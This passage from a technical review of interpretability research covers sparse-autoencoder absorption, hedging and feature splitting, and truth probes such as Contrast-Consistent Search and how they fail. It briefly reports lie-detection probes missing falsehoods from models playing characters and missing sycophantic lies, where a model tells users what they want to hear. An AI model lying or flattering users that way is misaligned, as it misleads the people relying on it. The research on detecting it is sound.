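Absorption requires both that the parent latent fails to fire and that some other latent carries the parent's direction. Zhang and colleagues found many cases that met only the first condition. In ReLU SAEs with fewer than about 50 active latents, the latents chosen for a letter fired on only 9 to 70 per cent of words starting with that letter, and no other latent absorbed the rest. These SAEs had no latent that properly represented the letter.

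Across all 36 SAEs, the share of words that the parent latents missed was almost unrelated to the absorption rate (r = 0.15). When the researchers counted only misses on which another latent associated with the letter fired, the correlation was 0.95. When they represented each letter by the smallest latent that covered at least 70 per cent of its words, only 19 per cent of the missed words were absorbed, but in wide, sparse Top-K SAEs the proportion was 50 to 71 per cent.

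Some misses come from the network rather than the SAE. The latent for B missed many Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-", and only 1 of the 84 that the probe classified correctly was absorbed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the first letter of these words only weakly. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about prompts. Adding an adjective to a prompt switches off some of its latents. If absorption were the cause, with more specific latents replacing the lost ones, Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, should lose latents at a different rate. The paper did not find the expected difference.

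The low rate for ReLU SAEs in the table therefore doesn't mean they represent letters well. Karvonen and colleagues ranked ReLU as the worst of the seven kinds on absorption. The two rankings probably differ because SAEBench's score includes partial absorption by several latents, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted only words on which the parent latents were inactive and one other latent supplied at least 40 per cent of the direction.

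Allowing more latents to fire reduces absorption but creates a different problem. These are the results of Zhang and colleagues for Top-K SAEs with 65,000 latents, where a child latent is any other latent with at least half of its words in the letter:

| Active latents | Words on which only a child latent fires | Chance that the parent fires when a child does | Precision of the parent latent | F1 of the parent latent |
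|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35% | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 160 | 4% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 640 | 0% | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

A latent's precision is the share of the words it fires on that start with the letter. With 640 active latents, the parent latent almost always fires when a child does, as the entailment requires. But it also fires on at least half the words of about nine letters, so it no longer represents any one of them. This SAE would rank best of the three if they were judged only by whether child latents imply their parent.

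### Is the absorbing latent really a child?

Under the theory, a child absorbs its parent, so an absorbing latent should fire only on words that start with the parent's letter. Zhang and colleagues checked this for 7,067 absorbing latents and found that about half of the words they fired on started with another letter. In one SAE, the latent for S missed 682 words, and one other latent absorbed 306 of them. That latent fired on "stasis" and "STOR", but also on "isStatic" and "RestController". It seems to detect the letters "st" anywhere in a word, which does not entail starting with S.

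In the toy model, a latent like this would worsen reconstruction, because it would add the S direction to words that lack it. The network's own feature may be broader than the human label. Zhang and colleagues found that the latents for letters usually meant something like "this letter near the start". Each one fired on 25 to 90 per cent of the words with its letter in second place, and the latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", where the letter comes later still. If so, entailment between two labels does not guarantee entailment between the features the SAE has to reconstruct. Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption is an overlap between two concepts in which the more specific one displaces the other. Absorption also occurred in the toy model when the child feature sometimes appeared without its parent. Entailment is enough to cause absorption, but weaker co-occurrence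 apparently can too.

The mechanism may also differ between kinds of SAE. The toy solution requires the encoder to learn "starts with S and not short". In Top-K SAEs with 20 active latents, the parent latent's score was positive on 85 to 96 per cent of the words where only a child fired, compared with 2 to 12 per cent for a random latent. The encoder had detected the letter, but the parent latent did not fire because 20 other latents scored higher.

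Zhang and colleagues also report that the encoder weights of parent and child latents are nearly at right angles, whereas the toy solution gives them a cosine of −0.71. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks. If the parent's encoder has to subtract N different children, its cosine with each child's encoder is −1/√(N + 1). One of these SAEs had about 79 absorbing latents per letter, which gives a cosine of about −0.11.

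### Hedging when the dictionary is too narrow

Absorption requires a separate latent for each concept. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a different distortion occurs when the dictionary has room for only one. The latent that should represent only the parent also mixes in some of the child, because reconstructing both concepts imperfectly gives a lower total error than reconstructing one perfectly.

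One demonstration used an SAE with a single latent and two perpendicular features, a parent and a child. The parent was present 25 per cent of the time and the child 5 per cent, always with its parent. The latent pointed mainly along the parent direction, but its cosine with the child was about a quarter of its cosine with the parent. The encoder and decoder showed the same mixture.

That quarter follows almost exactly from the covariance between the two concepts. If we ignore the rule that latents cannot be negative, the best single direction is the one along which the data vary most. The parent's presence has a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and the child's has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Their covariance is 0.0375, the same as for the labels "mammal" and "animal" in the thousand-word list. With these values, the best direction contains 0.25 units of the child for each unit of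 the parent. Using it instead of a pure parent latent reduces the remaining error from 0.0475 to 0.038.

An SAE is trained without labels, but when one concept entails another, their co-occurrence in the activations forces the same covariance as set inclusion does between labels. The calculation also explains why independent features did not mix in the latent, since their covariance is zero. When the researchers made the two features anti-correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the second. Mutually exclusive concepts are anti-correlated, so a narrow SAE's latent for "bird" might contain a little "not mammal".

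A stronger sparsity penalty did not prevent hedging between parent and child. The child never occurs without the parent, so mixing it into the parent's latent does not make that latent fire more often. For features that were only positively correlated, a strong enough penalty did remove the mixture.

The two distortions leave different traces:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | pressure for sparsity | pressure for accurate reconstruction |
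| Concepts with their own latent | both | only one |
| Parent latent when the child is present | silent or weak | stronger than usual |
| Where the error appears | parent's encoder and child's decoder | encoder and decoder of the same latent |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | worse | better |
| Relation between the concepts | entailment, or nearly constant co-occurrence | any correlation |

Based on the third row, a simple check is to compare the activity when only the parent is present with the activity when the child is present too. In the one-latent example, the calculated direction gives about 0.97 and 1.21, whereas full absorption would give 1 and 0.

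To measure hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 latents to each trained SAE and continued training it. For comparison, they also trained a copy without the added latents on the same text. If an old latent had contained part of a concept that now had its own latent, its decoder direction should move along the new latent's direction. The hedging score is the size of this movement minus the movement expected along 64 random directions. They used the decoder because absorption by a new child latent changes the parent's encoder but not its decoder.

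In Gemma-2-2B, the score was highest for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as the dictionary grew but was still above zero at 65,536 latents. The score covers every correlated pair of concepts, so it does not measure how much of the hedging comes from entailment.

Changing the width of an SAE cannot fix both absorption and hedging, because a narrower dictionary reduces absorption but increases hedging. The Matryoshka design makes a similar trade-off because its inner levels are themselves narrow SAEs. In either case, the direction of a latent named "animal" or "mammal" can contain part of the other concept, even if the network's own directions for the two are at right angles.

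## The case that logical consistency is evidence of representation

Logical relations between concepts can cause measurement errors, but they can also serve as a test. A probe that detects whether a network treats a statement as true should give opposite answers to "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are not mammals". If it doesn't, it is detecting something else. On this view, the logic that gives a label and its negation a correlation of −1 is useful because researchers can use it to work out in advance how a truth probe has to behave.

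### Searching for truth by its logical form

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the first prominent method that looks for a concept by its logical form. They wanted to recover what a language model has learned without relying on human labels or on the model's answers, which may repeat human errors. They argued that truth obeys rules that few other features inside a network are likely to obey, so researchers could use those rules to find it.

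CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer. For "Are cats mammals?", the text x⁺ is the question followed by "Yes", and x⁻ is the question followed by "No". The researchers run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token. These differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and also because one text is true and the other false. To remove the difference in wording, the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then gives each text a score p between 0 and 1, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

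loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is zero when at least one score is 0. For the question about cats, some possible scores give these losses:

| Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
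| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training needs both loss terms because a probe could minimize the consistency loss alone by giving every text 0.5, or the confidence loss alone by giving every text 0. The final answer is "yes" if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5. In the first row, this average is 0.85.

The last two rows have the same loss, although the probe treats "cats are mammals" as true in one and false in the other. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe's answers both as given and reversed, and kept the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50 per cent.

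"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) on ten datasets. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. When the prompts began with wrongly answered questions, meant to mislead the models, UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

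Kaarel Hänni, writing on LessWrong for a team of researchers, generalised the idea to writing down the relations a concept should satisfy and searching the network for features that satisfy them. A truth feature could be required to respect every rule of inference, such as the rule that if A is true and A implies B, then B is true. A preference feature could be required to be transitive. The team had not yet run these experiments, and Hänni notes that looking for utilities this way is difficult because the expected value of any quantity obeys the same rules.

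### Coherence as a standard for belief

Philosophers have their own reasons to care about consistency. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that an internal representation should meet, to some degree, to count as a belief. It should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer, be coherent, and work the same way across subjects (uniformity). The model should also use it to produce its output.

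Coherence applies to conjunctions and equivalent statements as well as negation. If a method measures belief in "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should also work on the two joined by "and". It should give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Herrmann and Levinstein argue that if the result depended on the wording, we could not say what the model believed.

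Coherence also has a practical advantage over accuracy because researchers can test it without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent representation can't mark both "even" and "odd" as true.

Logical consistency needs a careful definition. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) examines a measure that counts a violation only when the probabilities of a conclusion and its negation add up to more than 1. A model can satisfy this measure by giving both a low probability, in effect committing to neither. CCS penalizes this, since scores of 0.1 and 0.1 have a consistency loss of 0.64.

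### Any property of the question will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. Take any property h of a question that is either 1 or 0, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0,

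confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

The total is zero, the lowest possible value, and the probe's final answer is h. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so this probe answers yes. "Are cats birds?" has 12, so it answers yes again, with perfect confidence and consistency. A further theorem, which slightly corrects the confidence term, shows that one can convert any probe into a probe for any other yes-or-no property without changing its loss.

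Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had made a similar argument with more natural properties, such as "commonly believed". Some of these properties fail the test. "True and commonly believed" fails when a statement is true but few people believe it, because neither the statement nor its negation has the property, so both score 0 and the loss is 1. But "most people believe it" passes wherever most people have a view.

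As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the proof shows that these probes exist as functions, but not that a linear probe on real activations can compute them. To separate even-length questions from odd-length ones, for example, a linear probe would have to score "Yes" higher on the even-length questions and "No" higher on the odd-length ones. The activations would therefore need a direction for the combination of length and answer. Burns and colleagues could still be right that few such directions exist in practice.

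Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They made contrast pairs from film reviews, with one prompt in each pair ending by calling the review "positive" and the other "negative". They then added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the other half, and trained 50 CCS probes from different random starting points. The probes classified the reviews with 50 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing, but many separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts with 100 per cent accuracy.

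In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They may not have found a representation of what Alice believes, because, as the researchers note, a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end of the prompt.

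Farquhar and colleagues also tried a subtler prompt, which described Alice as an anti-capitalist who avoids giving "company" as the topic of a text. On texts about companies, nearly half the CCS probes matched Alice's answers. This result may not generalize, because Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce the findings on that dataset with three other models.

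### The contrast pairs did most of the work

If the loss doesn't single out truth, CCS must get its accuracy from something else, most likely the contrast pairs. The two texts in a pair have the same topic, length and style, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of what is unrelated to the answer. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows et al., 2023) showed that the final answer of a linear CCS probe depends only on this difference. The answer is "yes" when the difference has a positive component along the probe's direction.

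To see how much the loss contributes, one can keep the pairs and replace the loss. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the differences vary most and makes no use of consistency. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis by Scott Emmons which found that PCA was 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS in Burns and colleagues' own results. Fry and colleagues compared several methods on five datasets and three models:

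| How they chose the direction | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| at random | 63.9% |
| CCS | 71.1% |
| PCA on the differences | 73.1% |
| training with labels | 86.7% |

The most informative result is from the random directions, which account for about 14 of the 21 points by which CCS exceeds 50 per cent, despite having no training. On one model, GPT-Neo, they did slightly better than CCS (56.0 against 55.1 per cent).

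A CCS probe's final answers are also automatically consistent. Swapping the probe's scores for the two texts changes the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) to 1 minus its old value, so the answer flips. This is true for any weights, including random ones, so the fact that a CCS probe gives opposite answers to opposite questions is not evidence about the network.

Laurito and colleagues tried to repair CCS by changing the normalisation. They explain the Banana result by proposing that the network has a direction for the combination of the added word and the answer. Subtracting one average from all the "positive" texts and another from all the "negative" ones leaves some of this combination behind, with one sign for Banana pairs and the opposite sign for Shed pairs. A CCS probe can then fit this remainder as if it were a truth value.

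Their method, cluster normalisation, first averages the two activations in each pair, which cancels whatever differs between true and false. It then groups similar pairs, which should put Banana pairs in one group and Shed pairs in another, and subtracts the averages separately within each group. When random words were added to the prompts, the method raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 53 to 77 per cent and the accuracy of PCA from 51 to 81 per cent. A probe trained with labels reached 94 per cent.

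This method deals with distractions that sort the questions into groups, but Laurito and colleagues concede that it does not separate what the model knows from what a simulated character believes. Farquhar and colleagues expect that problem to persist, because a character with consistent opinions passes every test of consistency. The problem also applies to probes trained with labels. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight existing lie-detection probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably.

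Adding more rules to the loss has limited benefit. *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) builds on CCS to judge chains of reasoning. Its loss requires consistency under negation and the same verdict for chains that reach the same answer. But a probe could satisfy both requirements by picking an arbitrary answer to each question, approving every chain that reaches it and rejecting the rest.

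### From affirmative statements to negated ones

A fairer test is to train a probe without negations and then evaluate it on them. Levinstein and Herrmann did this on LLaMA 30b, with probes trained on labelled statements. The training statements were nearly all affirmative, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and the test statements included negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

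| Layer | Affirmative facts | Negated facts, trained on affirmative statements | Negated facts, after adding the affirmative versions and other negations to the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

The accuracies in the middle column are below 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing. A probe that did not respond to "not" would classify a negated statement the same way as its affirmative version, so it would be wrong about the negation whenever it was right about the original. Its accuracy here would be about 18 per cent. The real probes scored between that and chance.

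CCS did no better on these statements. Its loss was very low, between 0.003 and 0.013, but its accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent. In two of the three layers, the probes had learned only which sentences contained a negation. In one of these, scores averaged 0.99 for affirmative statements and 0.01 for negated ones. The reported probes had a hidden layer, which helps explain how this happened despite the normalisation. Once both groups have the same average activation, no linear probe can separate them completely, but a non-linear one can.

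Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation for the failure on negated statements. They found two directions related to truth. The general direction, G, separates true statements from false ones, whether or not they contain "not". Along the polarity-dependent direction, P, the sides swap for negated statements, so a statement's position reflects whether it would be true with the "not" removed. "Paris is not in France" is on the false side of G but the true side of P. A network might get something like P from word association alone, since "Paris" and "France" often appear together with or without "not".

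Suppose that G and P are the only differences between true and false statements. Among affirmative statements, the step from false to true is then proportional to G + P, and a difference-of-means probe will find that direction. Among negated statements, the step is proportional to G − P. How well the probe separates negated statements depends on the dot product of the two:

(G + P)·(G − P) = |G|² − |P|².

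If G is longer than P, the probe also works on negated statements. If P is longer, the probe labels them backwards, and if the two are equally long, it does no better than guessing. Bürger and colleagues' classifier uses G and separated simple true and false statements with 94 per cent accuracy.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured both directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, and their results fit this calculation well. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

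| Layers | Share of truth-related variance along G and P | Affirmative probe on negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| early (layer 7) | about 0.10 and 0.38 | almost perfectly backwards (AUC near 0) |
| transition (layer 12) | about 0.33 each | changing over |
| middle | G larger, P shrinking | carries over well |

In the early layers, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements, so testing only those would not have revealed a problem. Poulis and colleagues also point out that Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, and conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a general property of how models represent truth.

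The choice of layer can't fully explain the failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed near the end of the network. The model may matter too. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, in eight Llama models of increasing capability. The probes generalized to the negated statements on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. They conclude that the earlier failures were due to the models, not the probing methods.

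The trend is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. Bao and colleagues counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success and used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B, they chose layer 12, close to where Poulis and colleagues saw the two directions change places. A different layer might have given that model a better score. Their control is more convincing. Probes for the truth of statements about animals had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

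Even the choice of 0.5 as the baseline is questionable. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined Marks and Tegmark's 2023 truth probes, comparing them with a classifier given only the wording of the statements. When trained on statements about cities and tested on their negations, this classifier scored 0.35. When trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, it scored 0.00, presumably because the pairs of numbers that make the first kind true make the second kind false. The truth probes scored 0.07 on a model with 13 billion parameters and 0.55 on one with 70 billion. The larger model's probe looks useless against a baseline of 0.5, but a baseline of zero shows that it has clearly picked up something beyond the wording, although not enough to be a reliable truth detector.

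### Testing "and", "or" and "therefore"

Some tests of other logical relations are much easier to pass than tests of negation. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". All four kinds of probe had AUCs above 0.5 on every topic in Llama-3.1-8B, with better results for "and" on several topics.

A probe could pass both of these tests without any sensitivity to the connective. Suppose it scores each statement by the number of its halves that are true, which is 0, 1 or 2. An "and" statement is true only if it scores 2, and an "or" statement is false only if it scores 0. In each test, every true statement therefore ranks above every false one, and the AUC is 1. The two connectives differ only when exactly one half is true, which makes the "and" statement false and the "or" statement true. To detect that difference, a researcher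 has to put both kinds of statement in the same test and use a single threshold.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) studied how a premise changes a probe's score for a conclusion. One example asks whether New York's shortest period of daylight falls in December or June. The premises, that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in the northern winter, support "December" and contradict "June". The researchers trained logistic-regression probes on Llama-2-7B without any premises, so the training did not reward the probes for responding correctly to them.

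At the most accurate layer, the average score for a supported answer rose from 0.50 without the premises to 0.78 with them, and the score for a contradicted answer fell to 0.24. This is what a truth representation should do. But the scores also changed when they shouldn't have. Replacing the premises with random characters changed the score by about as much as the real premises did, and unrelated premises changed it by 90 per cent as much. Including premises in the training reduced these unwanted effects to between 50 and 60 per cent of the effect of the real premises.

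They also moved Llama-2-13B's activations for the premises towards "false" along the probe's direction. Supported answers then became less likely, as measured along the same direction, by up to about ten percentage points, and contradicted answers became more likely. So the direction plays some part in how the network gets from premises to conclusions.

Probes did worse when the truth of a statement depended on counting. In Poulis and colleagues' study, a probe trained on statements about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82, so the information was present but in a different direction.

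### What consistency can establish

A representation of truth must be at least roughly consistent. A direction that puts a statement and its negation on the same side does not represent truth, even if it is accurate on affirmative statements. But this failure is evidence only against that direction in that layer. For example, Poulis and colleagues' early-layer probes got negation backwards in a network whose middle layers handled it well.

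No amount of consistency is enough to show that a probe tracks truth. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to label 20 logically independent statements true or false, and each can be extended to every "not", "and" and "or" combination of them without contradiction. Only one matches the facts, and the others include the beliefs of characters, cultures and conspiracy theorists, which would be useful for a language model to represent. To choose among them, researchers need some statements whose truth values they already know, which is why Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy as well as coherence.

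They also require use, and a recent result shows why. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes perfectly separated true from false negated statements about geography in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus. OLMo 2's answers made little use of this information, and Apertus's answers tended to be backwards. Fine-tuning on example responses corrected both models' answers, while the probes stayed perfect throughout. A network can therefore contain a consistent and accurate direction that it doesn't yet use to answer.

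*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on any one of five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B also worked on the other four. However, they failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

Passing a consistency test is stronger evidence of representation when the probe's training did not already reward consistency. The CCS loss rewards opposite answers, so even a probe for the number of letters in a question can produce them. Training only on affirmative statements, however, does not teach a probe to reverse its answer at the word "not". A probe that responds only to "Paris" and "France" appearing together will get the negated statements wrong, so correct answers on those statements rule out that explanation.

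## Does feature splitting describe the model or the dictionary

A wider SAE usually shows more absorption and also feature splitting, in which several more specific latents replace one latent from a smaller SAE. A split in a "San Francisco" latent does not by itself show that the model has several San Francisco concepts. Each part entails the whole, but this is true of any division of a concept's examples, including divisions the model never uses.

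### From one latent to eleven

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) described feature splitting in a one-layer language model. In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent fired on base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, three did. One fired more on letters, another more on digits, and the third on strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384 latents, there were many more. The researchers conjectured that an SAE of unlimited size would find an ideal set of "true features", which smaller SAEs summarise more coarsely. However, latents also merged as the dictionary grew, so the splits did not form a neat tree.

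In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE split into two in the next and eleven in the largest.

When features split, a larger dictionary may be resolving finer concepts that the model already has, or training may be dividing a single concept among several latents because more are available. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that when a dictionary has more latents than the layer has concepts, the extra latents must either stay inactive or duplicate others.

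The largest Sonnet SAE still had concepts left to represent, even though about 65 per cent of its latents never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2 per cent in the smallest. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often it appeared in the text. The eleven San Francisco latents may therefore partly reflect how often people write about San Francisco.

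### What the F1 test detects

Chanin and colleagues chose the main latents for each letter by requiring each additional latent to raise the F1 score by more than 0.03, and they use the same rule to measure splitting. The scores come from k-sparse probes, linear probes that can use only k latents. The researchers first train a probe on all the latents with a penalty on its weights, then keep the k latents with the largest weights and train a new probe on those alone.

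An SAE on the first layer of Gemma-2-2B has separate latents for lowercase L (7112) and uppercase L (7657). The F1 score for "starts with L" rose clearly when the probe could use both latents instead of one. For "starts with N", adding a second latent made little difference.

The test would give the same result for any clean division of the L words. Suppose one latent fires on a share s of them and on nothing else, and a second latent fires on the rest. The first latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of s, so its F1 score is 2s/(1 + s). Adding the second raises the score to 1, which gives

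jump in F1 = (1 − s)/(1 + s).

For two equal halves the jump is 0.33, and it exceeds 0.03 whenever the smaller part contains more than about 6 per cent of the words. The property used to divide the words makes no difference. Latents for L words with an odd and an even number of letters would pass as easily as latents for uppercase and lowercase L words, because in both cases the two parts cover every L word by definition.

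A split requires some difference in the activations, since the encoder has to distinguish the parts. In the first layer, a difference between upper and lower case is a weak finding, because "L" and "l" are different tokens with different embeddings. The F1 score doesn't show whether later layers process them differently. Chanin and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they think either one latent or two could be useful.

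### New information and repackaged information

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the idea of true features more directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

To test completeness, the researchers "stitched" SAEs together by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent was novel, meaning it carried information the smaller SAE had missed. If the reconstruction got worse, the latent duplicated information already represented, so they swapped it in for its counterparts in the smaller SAE. Trying every combination would have taken too long, so they classified latents by decoder direction. In GPT-2 Small, a latent counted as novel if its cosine similarity with every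 latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 were novel compared with an SAE half its size, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10 per cent. The other 879 mostly covered information that the smaller SAE already had, but with fewer latents active at a time. Both readings of splitting therefore seem to be right about some latents.

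The exact proportions depend on the threshold, which the researchers set at 0.4 for Gemma-2-2B after looking at the data. Entailment also makes it harder to separate novel latents from the rest. In the toy model of absorption, the merged latent for "short" had a cosine of 0.71 with its parent, so it would narrowly fail to count as novel even though half of its direction was new.

Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggests that each combines several concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, but a blue square then activates two of them. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The "blue square" latent entails both "blue" and "square", but the network may have no separate concept for the combination.

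To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The "Einstein" latent broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. These meta-latents were similar to the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size.

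The meta-SAE explained 55.47 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The four wrong options were random latents, though, so a rough match of topic would often have been enough to identify the right one.

These results are good evidence that a wide SAE's latents aren't atomic, but the meta-latents may not be atomic either. A meta-SAE has its own size and sparsity constraint, so it could split and combine concepts in the same way. Absorption may also explain part of the decomposition, since it would put a "starts with E" direction into the Einstein latent even if the network represented the two separately.

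### Training against composition

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, used this diagnosis to design a training method. A small meta-SAE trains alongside the main SAE, which is penalised for every decoder direction that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild. In GPT-2 Large, this reduced the average strength of correlations between latents' firing by 7.5 per cent. A score for how closely written descriptions match the latents' activity rose from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3 per cent, and a penalty about three times as strong made the correlations worse.

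The new SAE also split some latents of an ordinary SAE of the same size, so changing the training objective can cause splitting without adding latents. The latent for "too" split into one for "excessively" and one for "also", and the latent for "let" split by use into suggesting, changing the subject and permitting. In Gemma 2 9B, the latent for "cookies" split into one for baking and two for web browsers.

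Levinson considers the objection that the new latents are merely narrower, and replies that in a real split the old latent should fire together with several distinct new ones, as it does in these examples. But set inclusion alone produces this pattern. If a part accounts for a share s of a rare latent's firing, the formula for parent and child labels gives a correlation of approximately √s between the part and the latent. The squared correlations of the parts therefore sum to about 1 for any exact division, however arbitrary.

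| Word | Description score before | Scores of the parts | Correlations of the parts with the old latent | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| too | 0.727 | 0.681, 0.174 | 0.710, 0.799 | 1.14 |
| let | 0.641 | 0.646, 0.273, 0.497 | 0.692, 0.486, 0.435 | 0.90 |
| cookies | 0.493 | 0.548, 0.345, 0.541 | 0.741, 0.875, 0.621 | 1.70 |

The sums for "too" and "let" are close to 1. The sum for "cookies" is higher, presumably because the two browser latents overlap. Only three of the eight parts have a better description score than the latent they came from, so these examples don't show that splitting makes latents easier to describe.

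The better evidence that feature splitting describes the model is where the splits fall. Baked cookies and browser cookies share little except a spelling, and an arbitrary split would be unlikely to separate them so neatly. But this argument does not clearly extend to the splitting of "San Francisco", where all the parts concern the same city.

### Five latents for coffee

If a split reveals finer concepts, a researcher should be able to say how the parts differ. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried this with five latents from a single SAE on layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. Another language model had described them as follows:

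- references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee
- mentions of coffee and related terms
- references to coffee and coffee-related experiences
- references to cafés and coffee culture
- references to coffee and its cultural significance.

For each latent, the researchers chose ten words or phrases that fitted its description, such as "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for the café latent. They then measured how strongly all five latents responded to each list, after rescaling the responses to make them comparable. The intended latent had the strongest response for only two of the five lists. The list for "cultural significance" activated the general coffee latent almost four times as much as the latent it was written for.

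The descriptions were not enough to distinguish these latents, but the latents may still differ in ways the descriptions missed. For example, the "wine and coffee" latent mostly fires after words such as "cup of" and "drank", including on "cup of poison". It doesn't fire on "coffee" alone, so a test using isolated words and short phrases was bound to underestimate it. The latent apparently detects something about drinking, so it would be wrong to label it a fragment of "coffee".

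### Cutting up a circle

Some splits may occur because the concept is continuous and has no parts. A quantity that varies gradually, such as colour, can lie on a curve or surface (a manifold) that no single latent can cover, much as the months form a ring in Mistral-7B.

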